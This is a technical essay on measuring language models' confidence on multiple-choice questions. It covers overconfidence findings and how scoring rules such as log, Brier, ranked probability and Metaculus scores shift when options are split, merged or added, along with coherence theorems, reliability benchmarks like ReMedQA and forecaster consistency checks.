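Models give competing options too much confidence even when they can see all the options. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models four-option MMLU questions and asked, one option at a time, how likely each was to be correct. The four confidences should total 100%. When the conversation presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the user appeared to have supplied the answer, the totals were 135% to 243%.

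So the size of the excess depends partly on who seems to have given the answer. This seems to be evidence that suggestibility isn't the whole explanation, because a model that merely accepted what others told it should be more confident in the user's answers than in its own. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its own answers, by 8 to 22 points.

Few studies have directly tested distractors on the leading models of 2026, but overconfidence persists. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which didn't vary the options, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers in its top confidence band, with an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were correct. Newer models aren't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than Google's previous generation. On questions whose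 answers nobody could know, strong models were underconfident. They gave 25% confidence, the test's level for "I don't know", but guessed right far more often.

### Confidence in what?

Distractors can expose overconfidence, as they did in GPT-4.1's answers about the Mufti, but they can also change what the tester is measuring. Suppose a model answering the solar plant question assigns 30% probability to 1998, 10% each to 2001 and 2004, and 50% to all other years together. Asked without options, it should say 1998 with 30% confidence. If the tester lists the three years and promises that one is right, it should say 1998 with 60% confidence. Both numbers can be perfectly calibrated, because the second is the probability that 1998 is right given that the answer is on the list.

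DINCO avoids part of this problem because the model has already answered and is never shown the rivals side by side. But the division makes the confidence depend on the list again. In the worked example, the three years get a third each, which leaves nothing for a year that the model didn't write. With nine distinct rivals at 80% instead of two, the confidence in 1998 would have been 0.10, even with the same plant and the same answer from the model.

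Judging a rival answer also gives the model new text to react to. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that giving each year 80% confidence may not be strictly irrational, because the mention of a year could be evidence for it. Treating the mention as evidence is reasonable when an informed person asks "Was it 1998?", but not when a program inserts a year that the model made up.

GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA is 0.037 when it chooses from four options that include the right answer, and 0.450 when it is given only the question. The higher figure is the relevant one for users who will ask questions without listing possible answers.

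## How scoring rules respond when options are added, split or merged

Arithmetic alone can show how a scoring rule responds to a new list of options: keep the model's beliefs fixed and coherent, and change only the list. Suppose a town gets most of its electricity from rooftop solar panels, and a model gives "solar" a probability of 0.4 and "a fossil fuel" 0.6. The table below scores this forecast on the original list and on three edited versions. It includes two measures that the earlier examples did not use. One is the Brier score divided by the number of options K, which is how Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, defines it. The other is the spherical score, a third proper rule, which Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, write as

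$$\text{spherical score} = 1 - \frac{p_c}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}.$$

Lower is better for every score in the table.

| List | Probabilities | Top choice | Log | Brier | Brier ÷ K | Spherical | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, fossil fuel | 0.4, 0.6 | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Fossil fuel split into coal, oil and gas | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Right | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 1.33 |
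| Tidal power added | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Solar split into rooftop panels and solar farms | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | Wrong | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Splitting the fossil fuels into separate options turns a wrong answer into a right one and cuts the Brier score by a third. It also doubles the entropy, so the model looks both more accurate and less certain, although its underlying probabilities haven't changed. The log score doesn't change either. Merging the fuels again reverses these effects.

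Tidal power has a probability of zero, so adding it should not change the score. The log, Brier and spherical scores stay the same, but the divided Brier score falls by a third. A test-writer could bring the divided Brier score as close to zero as they liked by adding options that nobody would choose.

### Why each score moves

A part of a category can't be more probable than the whole, so splitting a wrong option can move the right answer into first place but can't move it out. Splitting the right option can only lower the right answer's rank or leave it unchanged.

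Splitting a wrong option doesn't change $p_c$, so the log score stays the same. For the Brier score, expanding the squares gives

$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - 2p_c + \sum_k p_k^2.$$

If a wrong option with probability p becomes n parts with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the score changes by

$$\sum_i p_i^2 - p^2 = -2\sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j.$$

This is never positive, so splitting a wrong option always improves the Brier score or leaves it unchanged. An even split into n parts improves it by p²(1 − 1/n), which is 0.36 × 2/3 = 0.24 for the fossil fuels. Each additional part improves the score by less, and the score can't go below (1 − $p_c$)², or 0.36 here. The spherical score contains the same sum of squares, so it also improves or stays the same.

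Splitting the correct option makes the Brier score worse. If the part that is still correct has probability t and the other part has probability u, the score rises by 2u(1 − t). In the rooftop panel example, t is 0.3 and u is 0.1, so the score rises by 2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.14.

Splitting the fossil fuels improves accuracy and the Brier score in this town only because the fuels are wrong answers. The model's forecast gives a 60% chance that one of the three fuels is right. Under that forecast, the split lowers expected accuracy from 60% to 40% and worsens the expected Brier score from 0.48 to 0.72. The expected log score is the entropy of the forecast, which rises by 0.6 × ln 3 = 0.66. This is the 60% chance that a fuel is right multiplied by the log score for an even guess among three. Over many questions, splitting options without regard to the answer key makes a test harder, but a test-writer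 who uses the key to split only wrong answers gets the improvement every time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the list of options because it uses only the confidence in the top option. Suppose the model makes the same forecast for many towns, and solar is right in 70% of them. With two options, the model picks "a fossil fuel" with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 30% of the time. With four options, it picks solar with a confidence of 0.4 and is right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.30 in both cases, but the model is overconfident with two options and underconfident with four.

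Merging options can also hide a calibration error completely. If a model gives natural gas 0.5, coal and oil 0.1 each, and solar 0.3 for every town, but gas is right in only 20% of towns, its ECE on the four-option list is 0.30. Merging gas, coal and oil into "fossil fuel" gives that option a probability of 0.7, so if a fossil fuel is right in 70% of towns, the ECE on the merged list is zero.

### Coarse and fine questions

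Choosing rooftop panels can be one question or two: whether the source is solar or a fossil fuel, and then, given that it is solar, which kind. The model gives rooftop panels three quarters of solar's probability, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\underbrace{-\ln 0.3}_{1.20} = \underbrace{-\ln 0.4}_{0.92} + \underbrace{-\ln 0.75}_{0.29}.$$

The direct log score equals the log score for the coarse question plus the log score for the finer one. If solar farms had been the right answer, the sum would be 0.92 + 1.39 ≈ 2.30. Brier scores don't add up this way. When rooftop panels are the right answer, the Brier scores for the two questions total 0.845, while the direct score is 0.86. When solar farms are the right answer, they total 1.845, while the direct score is 1.26.

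Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) prove in *Entropy-Regularized Inference* that the log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that is both local and satisfies what they call aggregation coherence. This condition requires that, however the outcomes are grouped into categories, the score for a detailed forecast equals the score for the coarse forecast across categories plus the score for the detail within the category that occurred.

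The main idea of the proof is short. By locality, the score is some function f of one probability. If a category has probability p and the correct part has a share s of it, aggregation coherence requires

$$f(p\,s) = f(p) + f(s).$$

The only well-behaved functions that turn products into sums are multiples of the logarithm, and the scoring rule must be proper, which fixes the sign of the multiple. We can still choose the scale and add a term that depends on the outcome but not on the forecast.

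This theorem depends heavily on locality. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a 1966 proof that, with more than two options, the log score is already the only proper rule that is local. Someone who thinks the probabilities on wrong answers should count can reject locality, and the theorem then gives them no reason to prefer the log score.

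Additivity is still useful for detecting whether a model's probabilities change when a choice is split into stages. Polson and Zantedeschi compare it to Luce's choice axiom, since both concern choices made in stages. If a model's log scores for the two stages don't add up to its direct score, its probabilities must have changed, because the scoring rule can't cause the difference. On Joy's question about the tennis service line, Jev's log score was 0.19 when it chose directly and 0.34 in two steps, while Laya's was 9.2 directly and 0.05 in two steps.

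Splitting an option can change the log score if the tester scores a separate yes-or-no question for every option. In the town example, the log scores for these questions add up to 1.83 for solar and fossil fuel but 1.59 after the split, because the penalties for three modest errors total less than the penalty for one large error. *metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* explains that multiple-choice questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus score only the option that turns out to be right, unlike its older question groups, which score every option.

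### Near-zero probabilities and the rest of the forecast

Under the log score, one confident error can outweigh many good answers. Suppose model X assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 99 two-option questions and one in a trillion on the last, while model Y assigns it 0.7 on all 100. Model X's average log score is 0.38, worse than model Y's 0.36. Under the Brier score, model X does much better, at 0.04 against 0.18. If a model assigns the right answer a probability of exactly zero even once, its average log score is infinite. This could easily happen with Jev's rounded probabilities.

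Whether this is a flaw depends on how much harm a confident error does. For software that acts without human review, giving the true answer zero probability may be as bad as the log score implies. But the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion often reflects a model's arithmetic more than its knowledge.

Testers can cap the log penalty by setting a minimum probability. Metaculus, for example, keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. But a minimum breaks additivity. Suppose the minimum is 0.01, and a model gives a category a probability of 0.05 and the correct part of it a tenth of that. Scoring the two stages separately gives a total penalty of 3.00 + 2.30 = 5.30, but the direct forecast of 0.005 counts as 0.01 and gets a penalty of only 4.61.

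Scoring rules also differ in how they treat errors of equal size. Machete shows that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, the log score favors the less certain one, the spherical score favors the more certain one, and the Brier score treats them equally. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same expected Brier score, but 0.6 has the better expected log score.

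A more basic objection to the logarithmic score is that it ignores how a forecast spreads the remaining probability, although this can also be a virtue. Suppose one student gives the right answer 0.40 and a single distractor 0.60, and another gives the right answer 0.34 and three distractors 0.22 each. The second student gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.58 against 0.72, despite giving the right answer less probability. Bickel expects students to find such a result unfair. A teacher might reply that the first student had mostly settled on a specific mistake.

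In practice, the rules often rank people similarly on a given list of options. Bickel compared them on five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities for four options per question. The rank correlation between the log score and the quadratic score was between 0.906 and 0.999 on single questions and 0.991 for the whole exam. The quadratic score is the Brier score with its sign and starting point changed. In an older experiment, 72 people forecast stock prices using five options, and the correlation was between 0.768 and 0.938. The choice of rule matters much more for comparisons between lists, because the rules then give different results even when the beliefs are identical.

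The Brier score also has uniqueness theorems. Bickel cites a proof by the economist Reinhard Selten that only the quadratic (Brier) score is neutral, meaning that reporting forecast A when B is true receives the same average penalty as reporting B when A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two other sets of conditions that single out the Brier score. The choice of scoring rule therefore depends on which conditions one thinks a rule should meet.

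### Ruling out a false answer

Removing a false option can worsen the Brier score, as in a case philosophers have debated. A detective suspects Tom, Dick and Harry, with probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Tom did it. New evidence rules out Harry and has no bearing on the other two, so the detective rescales their probabilities to 1/4 and 3/4. Lewis and Fallis point out that the Brier score gets worse, rising from 1.10 to 1.13, although the detective has discarded a falsehood and learned nothing misleading. They propose a principle called Elimination, under which ruling out a false option while the others keep their ratios should always count as an improvement. The log and spherical scores satisfy this principle, unlike the Brier score.

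They also describe a longer version, in which each wrong option is three times as probable as the right one and the evidence removes the wrong options one at a time:

| Wrong options left | Probability of the right one | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score gets steadily worse down the table until the last step. Read from the bottom up, the table shows what happens when a test-writer adds distractors to a question that the model gets wrong. As the number of distractors rises from one to ten, the probability the model gives the correct answer falls from 25% to 3%, but its Brier score improves.

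The same thing can happen in the solar example. If "wind" takes 0.10 and the other two options shrink in proportion, solar falls from 0.40 to 0.36, but the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.720 to 0.711. In general, with $S = \sum_k p_k^2$ for the original list, a new wrong option with probability a improves the Brier score whenever

$$a < \frac{2\,(S - p_c)}{1 + S}.$$

For solar and fossil fuel, the limit is 0.158. The right side is positive only if $S > p_c$, so the effect can't occur when the right answer is already the most probable.

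Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, defends scores that violate Elimination. Dunn argues that a good forecast should give high probability to the truth and low probability to each falsehood, and that a forecaster who concentrates probability on one false option does worse on the second count than one who spreads it over several. The detective has become 75% sure that Dick is guilty, which may outweigh the small gain in Tom's probability. Dunn also quotes Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield's opposite principle, that how probability is divided among false options shouldn't matter at all.

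*Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) replies with cases from the history of science. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment counted against a stationary ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The truth, that there is no ether, seemed unlikely at the time. If no ether has a probability of 0.04 and two ether theories have 0.48 each, ruling out one of the theories worsens the Brier score from 1.38 to 1.69, yet hardly anyone would call the experiment a step backward.

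Putting too much probability on one false option can't explain every such case. In another example, a scientist in 1999 assigns a probability of 0.45 to the true account of what causes autism, 0.50 to a purely genetic cause and 0.05 to a vaccine. Studies then rule out the vaccine. The Brier score still gets slightly worse, rising from 0.555 to 0.562, although no false option ends up with a probability much above one half.

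In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park questions how Lewis and Fallis measure the effect of evidence. Lewis and Fallis compare the ratios of new to old probabilities, and by that measure Tom and Dick gained equally. By subtraction, Tom's probability rose by 0.11 and Dick's by 0.32, so the evidence favored Dick, the wrong man. Park proves that the Brier score never gets worse when the true option's probability rises by at least as much as every other option's. The spherical score fails this subtraction version of the test, and the log score passes both the subtraction and ratio versions.

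When an option is added or removed, rescaling the other options' probabilities preserves the ratios between them, so ratios are the more natural measure. That favors the log score for comparing lists of different lengths. It doesn't settle whether a score should depend on how probability is spread among the wrong answers when the list stays the same.

### Credit for a near miss

Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, but the Brier score can get worse when a forecaster rules out the one furthest from it. In Dunn's example, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to an evening with both rain and wind, which is the true outcome, and 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. Ruling out "neither" raises the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.57, and that of wind by the same amount. Yet the Brier score over the four options worsens from 1.08 to 1.10.

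Dunn solves this by scoring the component statements, here "it will rain" and "it will be windy", and giving them most of the weight. The squared error on each then falls from 0.36 to 0.18. The weights depend on what the forecaster or the tester cares about, so two testers could score the same forecast differently. The method also needs options that break down into components. Lewis and colleagues note that this fails for the ether, since the question of how it moves arises only if it exists.

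A proper score can give only limited credit for probability placed on false options close to the truth. The philosopher Graham Oddie proposed that a score should never get worse when all the probability on false options moves to the false option nearest the truth, and proved that no proper score obeys this rule. Dunn rejects the rule, again because it allows complete confidence in a falsehood.

When the options have a natural order, such as dates or amounts, the ranked probability score gives credit for near misses without any choice of components. It compares running totals. With $F_j$ for the total probability of the first j categories, and $O_j$ equal to 1 if the right one is among them and 0 if not,

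$$\text{ranked probability score} = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} (F_j - O_j)^2.$$

Lower is better. With two options, it is half the Brier score as defined here. Suppose a solar plant opened in the 1990s, and two models choose among three decades:

| | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | Log | Brier | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Far miss | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

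The log and Brier scores are the same for these forecasts. The ranked score is twice as bad for the far miss, because that forecast's running total is still only 0.4 after the 2000s. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) calls this property sensitivity to distance. It can help tell forecasters apart. For example, Machete cites a study of British inflation forecasts in which the ranked score separated individual forecasters better than a quadratic score did.

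The ranked score depends by design on the order of the options. Scoring the decades in the order 1990s, 2010s, 2000s would swap the two results. A tester can still shuffle the options in the prompt, as long as the program restores their natural order before scoring. Coal, oil and solar have no natural order, so a ranked score for them would be meaningless.

Splitting a category also affects the ranked probability score differently from the Brier score. The old running totals stay the same and the new boundary adds another squared term, so the score can only get worse or stay level. If the 2000s are split into two halves with 0.3 each, the near miss goes from 0.36 to 0.45. Even an option with zero probability can change the score. Without the 2000s on the list, the far miss would score 0.36 instead of 0.72. For numerical forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score avoids this dependence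 on the categories by measuring the gap between forecast and outcome along the whole scale instead of at each boundary. *Scoring Rules* illustrates the continuous score with two forecasts of the goals in a soccer match that tie on the log score. One does worse on the continuous score because it gave substantial probability to results far from the real one.

### How Metaculus adjusts for the number of options

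A log score of 0.92 is worse than an even guess between two options, which costs 0.69, and better than an even guess among four, which costs 1.39. Metaculus builds this comparison into its Baseline score, which is 0 for giving every option the same probability and 100 for certainty in the right one. For N options, Metaculus uses the formula

$$\text{Baseline score} = 100 \times \frac{\ln p_c - \ln(1/N)}{\ln N}.$$

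Higher scores are better. Like chance-corrected accuracy, this score measures performance relative to guessing, so it depends on the number of options. The model that gives solar a probability of 0.4 scores −32 with two options and +34 after the fossil fuel option is split into three. Adding six options with zero probability to the original pair would raise its score to +56.

This dependence comes from the comparison with guessing, and it occurs under other rules too. Bickel rescales the quadratic and spherical scores in the same way, with 0 for an even guess and 1 for certainty. In the solar example, the quadratic score then rises from −0.44 on the first list to 0.36 on the second, and the spherical score from −0.52 to 0.51. Under all three rules, the same belief scores worse than an even guess on one list and better on the other, because an even guess gives solar a probability of 0.50 on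 the first list and 0.25 on the second.

Dividing by ln N also gives questions with more options less weight when scores are averaged across questions. Doubling the probability of the right answer adds 100 points with two options but 33 with eight. Metaculus lists the worst possible scores as −897 for a yes-or-no question and −232 for one with eight options, although both come from assigning the right answer a probability of 0.1%. Within a single question, the division scales everyone's score equally, so honest reporting is still the best strategy and the ranking doesn't change.

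Metaculus' other main measure, the Peer score, avoids the problem by comparing forecasters with each other instead of with chance. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. The number of options doesn't appear in the formula, so splitting a wrong category doesn't change anyone's Peer score if everyone's beliefs stay the same. However, a Peer score depends on who else took part, and it can't show whether the whole group did better than chance.

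## Which invariances to require, and of what

When a tester edits a list of options, the model's probabilities, its score, or both might need to stay the same. For example, splitting a category shouldn't change the total probability the model gives that category, but it may reasonably change the accuracy. The table covers seven edits. "Fixed" allows for the variation a model shows across repeated runs of the same prompt.

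| Change | Model's probabilities | Score | Reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder | Fixed | Fixed | Order carries no information about the answer | Options such as "both A and B"; the ranked probability score needs the natural order |
| Relabel | Fixed | Fixed | Letters are arbitrary | Labels with a meaning, such as "banking" in a decision model |
| Add an irrelevant option | Odds between the old options fixed; each may shrink in proportion | Log score worsens by −ln(1 − a), where a is the new option's share; accuracy falls only if the new option wins | A wrong option is usually no evidence about the others | A test-writer chose the option to resemble the right answer |
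| Add a duplicate | The two wordings share the original's probability; other options fixed | Fixed, if the tester adds up wordings with the same meaning | A second name is not a second possibility | If only one option can be right, a test-wise model may reject both |
| Split | The parts add up to the old total | Log score fixed if the split option is wrong, worse or equal if it is right; accuracy and Brier score free to change | The facts are the same, but the question is finer | The category's name means something different from its parts |
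| Merge | The new total equals the sum of the parts | Log score fixed if all the merged options are wrong, better or equal if one is right; accuracy and Brier score free to change | The question is coarser | As for splitting |
| Replace the right answer with "none of the above" | "None" gets at least the removed answer's share; odds between the others fixed | Free to change, so report it separately | "None" covers the removed answer and everything else unlisted, but the model must now think of the answer itself | "Which is best?" questions, where another option becomes right |

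Cloze scoring and Runoff pass the reordering test by design. Their passing is useful to the caller, but it isn't evidence of good judgment.

### The conflict over duplicates

Two requirements in the table conflict if a tester applies them to every option. The first is that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones, and the second is that wordings with the same meaning keep the same total probability.

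Suppose a model gives solar a probability s and natural gas g, with s + g = 1. The tester adds "fossil gas", another name for natural gas, and the probabilities become s′, g′ and f. The two requirements are

$$\frac{s'}{g'} = \frac{s}{g} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g' + f = g.$$

The second requirement leaves s′ equal to s. The first then makes g′ equal to g, so f must be zero. Both requirements can hold only if the added name gets no probability.

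That can't work in general, because the tester could have started with "fossil gas" and added "natural gas". By the same argument, natural gas would then have to get zero. The final list is the same either way, so a model whose answer depends only on that list can satisfy both requirements only if it gave gas no probability to begin with.

For factual questions, adding a paraphrase of an option should leave the total probability of that answer fixed, as elimination by aspects predicts. The odds requirement then applies to meanings instead of wordings. If solar was three times as probable as natural gas before the paraphrase was added, it should stay three times as probable as the two gas options combined. When the options included a paraphrase, Jev met neither requirement exactly.

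Someone still has to decide which options mean the same thing, the same difficulty that "Paris" and "France" caused for semantic entropy. Options can also overlap without being duplicates, like "natural gas" and "a fossil fuel". Rewriting such a list as a partition before the test is simpler than correcting the probabilities afterward.

### Incoherent answers as errors

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to solar in one question and 0.50 to "a fossil fuel" in another, when exactly one of those answers must be right. There is a strong case that this is an error and that a tester can penalize it without knowing the right answer.

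The case rests on a theorem that Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, and no other forecast scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. Bruno de Finetti had already studied the question for squared errors, and the 2007 proof covers every continuous proper scoring rule. The proof assumes that the tester scores each event as a yes-or-no question and adds up the penalties.

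This table applies squared errors to the energy example:

| Forecast for solar and fossil fuel | Coherent? | Penalty if solar is right | Penalty if a fossil fuel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.50 | No | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | Yes | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 2.00 | 0 |

The forecast of 0.60 and 0.40 beats the incoherent one by 0.02 whichever source is right.

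The proof is geometric. Each possible outcome is a point, here (1, 0) for solar and (0, 1) for a fossil fuel. The coherent forecasts are the mixtures of these points, which form the line between them. An incoherent forecast f lies off the line. If g is the nearest point on the line, then for every outcome v,

$$\text{distance}(v, g)^2 \le \text{distance}(v, f)^2 - \text{distance}(g, f)^2.$$

The penalty is the squared distance to the outcome, so moving from f to g always lowers it. Other proper scoring rules need a different measure of distance, but the argument has the same form.

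The theorem doesn't identify which coherent forecast is right. Two coherent forecasts in the table are 0.90 and 0.10, and 0.60 and 0.40. The first is far better if solar is right and far worse if it isn't. Any coherent forecast that gives solar a probability between about 0.588 and 0.608 beats the incoherent one whichever answer is right, so even that requirement leaves a range of forecasts. A model can also be coherent and completely wrong. If solar is right, the last forecast in the table gets the worst possible penalty, while the incoherent one gets 0.34.

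The result also depends on scoring every event. A tester who used only the log score of the right answer would give the incoherent model a better score, because its probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50 are higher than the coherent 0.60 and 0.40. If the tester scores every event, a proper rule already penalizes incoherence, and the size of any additional penalty would be arbitrary.

### Probabilities that belong to a list

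The theorem compares forecasts made on the same evidence. But a promise that the right answer is on the list is itself evidence, as in the question about the solar plant's opening date. On this view, a probability has meaning only relative to its list, so models should be compared only on lists with the same options and the same treatment of order.

GPT-4o's calibration errors differ greatly with and without options, which supports this view. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) supports it indirectly, with results from 20 models that chose between two defensible courses of action. Changing features such as the topic or the model's role could move the scores by more than 20% of the scale, yet the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. *GYROval* therefore recommends publishing the mix of questions along with the scores.

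However, this view can excuse too much. Changing the order of the options gives no information about the town's electricity. A bank's fixed list of categories is just as uninformative, so a model has no good reason to change its odds when the bank adds a category. Using matched lists makes a comparison fair even if the model responds unreasonably to other lists.

### The accuracy a user would get

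Someone who buys a decision model to sort messages may reasonably care only how many it sorts correctly. Consistency can reduce accuracy, as it did when Jev answered a yes-or-no question about each label. Laya was more accurate when it chose a broad category first, although those answers often contradicted its direct ones. If the bank's list never changes, the model's response to other lists may never matter.

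A tester seldom knows which lists users will supply. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population those questions might come from. Testers face the same choice with lists of options. A score on one fixed list is enough for the bank, but a developer whose customers write their own lists needs an average over many. Software that acts only above a probability threshold needs to be tested for more than accuracy.

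The requirements therefore depend on the use. When a user has a real list of options, accuracy on that list should come first. Comparing models requires matched lists. Coherence matters most when someone combines several answers or has no answer key. Sensitivity to the order and labels of the options is worth measuring for every use, since in most questions neither carries information about the answer.

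### Reliability scores in ReMedQA

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, report reliability alongside accuracy for 11 models on medical exam questions. They asked each question in seven versions:

- the original
- the right answer always at D
- no letters
- Roman numerals instead of letters
- a request for the three wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the right answer
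- no options, with a free answer that another model matched to the original list

ReAcc is the share of questions a model gets right in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy when "none" is right | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 64.1% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
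| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 55.2% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 58.0% | 29.4% | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| MediPhi-3.8B | 54.9% | 25.1% | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same average accuracy, but the share of questions answered correctly in every version was 8.5 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS-120B. The gap between ReCon and ReAcc shows that GPT-5-mini gave the same wrong answer all seven times on at least 4.8% of questions.

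But ReAcc can't exceed a model's accuracy on the hardest version, which was the one with "none". GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% on that version and between 80.8% and 90.6% on the other six. Most of the gap between its average accuracy and its ReAcc therefore comes from a change that makes the task harder, rather than from sensitivity to letters or positions. A ReAcc based only on reordering and relabelling would measure that sensitivity much better.

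The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs. They also limited the commercial models' reasoning, which may have understated what those models can do. Medical training gave no consistent advantage. MediPhi and MedGemma scored lower on ReAcc than the general models they came from, while Llama3-Med42-8B scored higher than Llama-3-8B (12.9% against 8.9%).

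### Consistency checks for forecasters

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because the right answer may not be known for years. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten such checks. To measure each violation, they imagined a trader who bets against the model by proposing consistent probabilities and earns the improvement in log score, summed over the related questions. The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. This profit measures, in log-score units, the improvement that Predd and colleagues proved must exist.

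For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p\,(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. The solar and fossil fuel forecast of 0.70 and 0.50 gives 0.043. The trader's best replacement for solar's 0.70 is then 0.604, while minimizing squared error gives 0.60. The "nearest" coherent forecast therefore depends on the scoring rule.

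The researchers correlated these violations with Brier scores on questions from two forecasting platforms and on questions made from news articles. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last two columns show how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each check.

| Check | Correlation, platforms | Correlation, news | o1-mini failed, platforms | o1-mini failed, news |
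|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording makes no difference | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more probable than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional probabilities agree | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | – | – |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, ahead of the models' MMLU error rates, whose correlations with the Brier score were 0.55 and 0.38. But each correlation comes from about a dozen combinations of model and prompt, and stronger models may simply be better at both tasks. The models date from 2024, and newer ones can be much more coherent, as Potash found for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

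Paleka and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's consistent ones. This made the model more consistent on the checks they used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a better score only for the related questions in total, because the researchers scored only the original questions. For example, if solar is right, moving it from 0.70 to 0.60 raises the penalty on that question from 0.09 to 0.16, while the penalty on the fossil fuels question falls by more.

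A model can also pass many checks by giving uninformative answers. For example, one that always answers 50% passes the first two checks in the table. A consistency score is therefore useful alongside an accuracy score but can't replace it.

### Official guidance and testing software

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as preliminary and voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that changes in prompt format may cause random or systematic variation in results. The researchers ask NIST to go further by making repeated runs and deliberate prompt changes a basic part of testing, with reliability scores reported alongside accuracy. In their own study, they ran each task five times and found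 that AI agents' reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published advice for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers multiple-choice tests and recommends running several trials per question, recording all settings, and tuning the prompt on separate questions. It gives no advice on the order of the options. Repeating a question with the options in the same order would measure run-to-run variation but would not detect a preference for the letter A.

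Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets testers decide whether to shuffle the answer options. UK AISI's *Solvers* explains that they can do this when they load the questions. Otherwise, the options stay in their original order. After a shuffle, the software updates the answer key, and a fixed seed makes the shuffle repeatable. One shuffle prevents the key from favoring a particular letter, but each question still appears in only one order, so the tester can't calculate a flip rate.

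Testing every order is rarely practical, because the number of orders grows much faster than the number of rotations as options are added. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that a fixed budget is better spent varying the order than repeating one order. In a comparison at equal cost, GPT-4's agreement rate was 62.5% with varied positions and 60.9% with repetition alone, while ChatGPT's rates were 58.7% and 55.6%.

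### A reporting protocol and its cost

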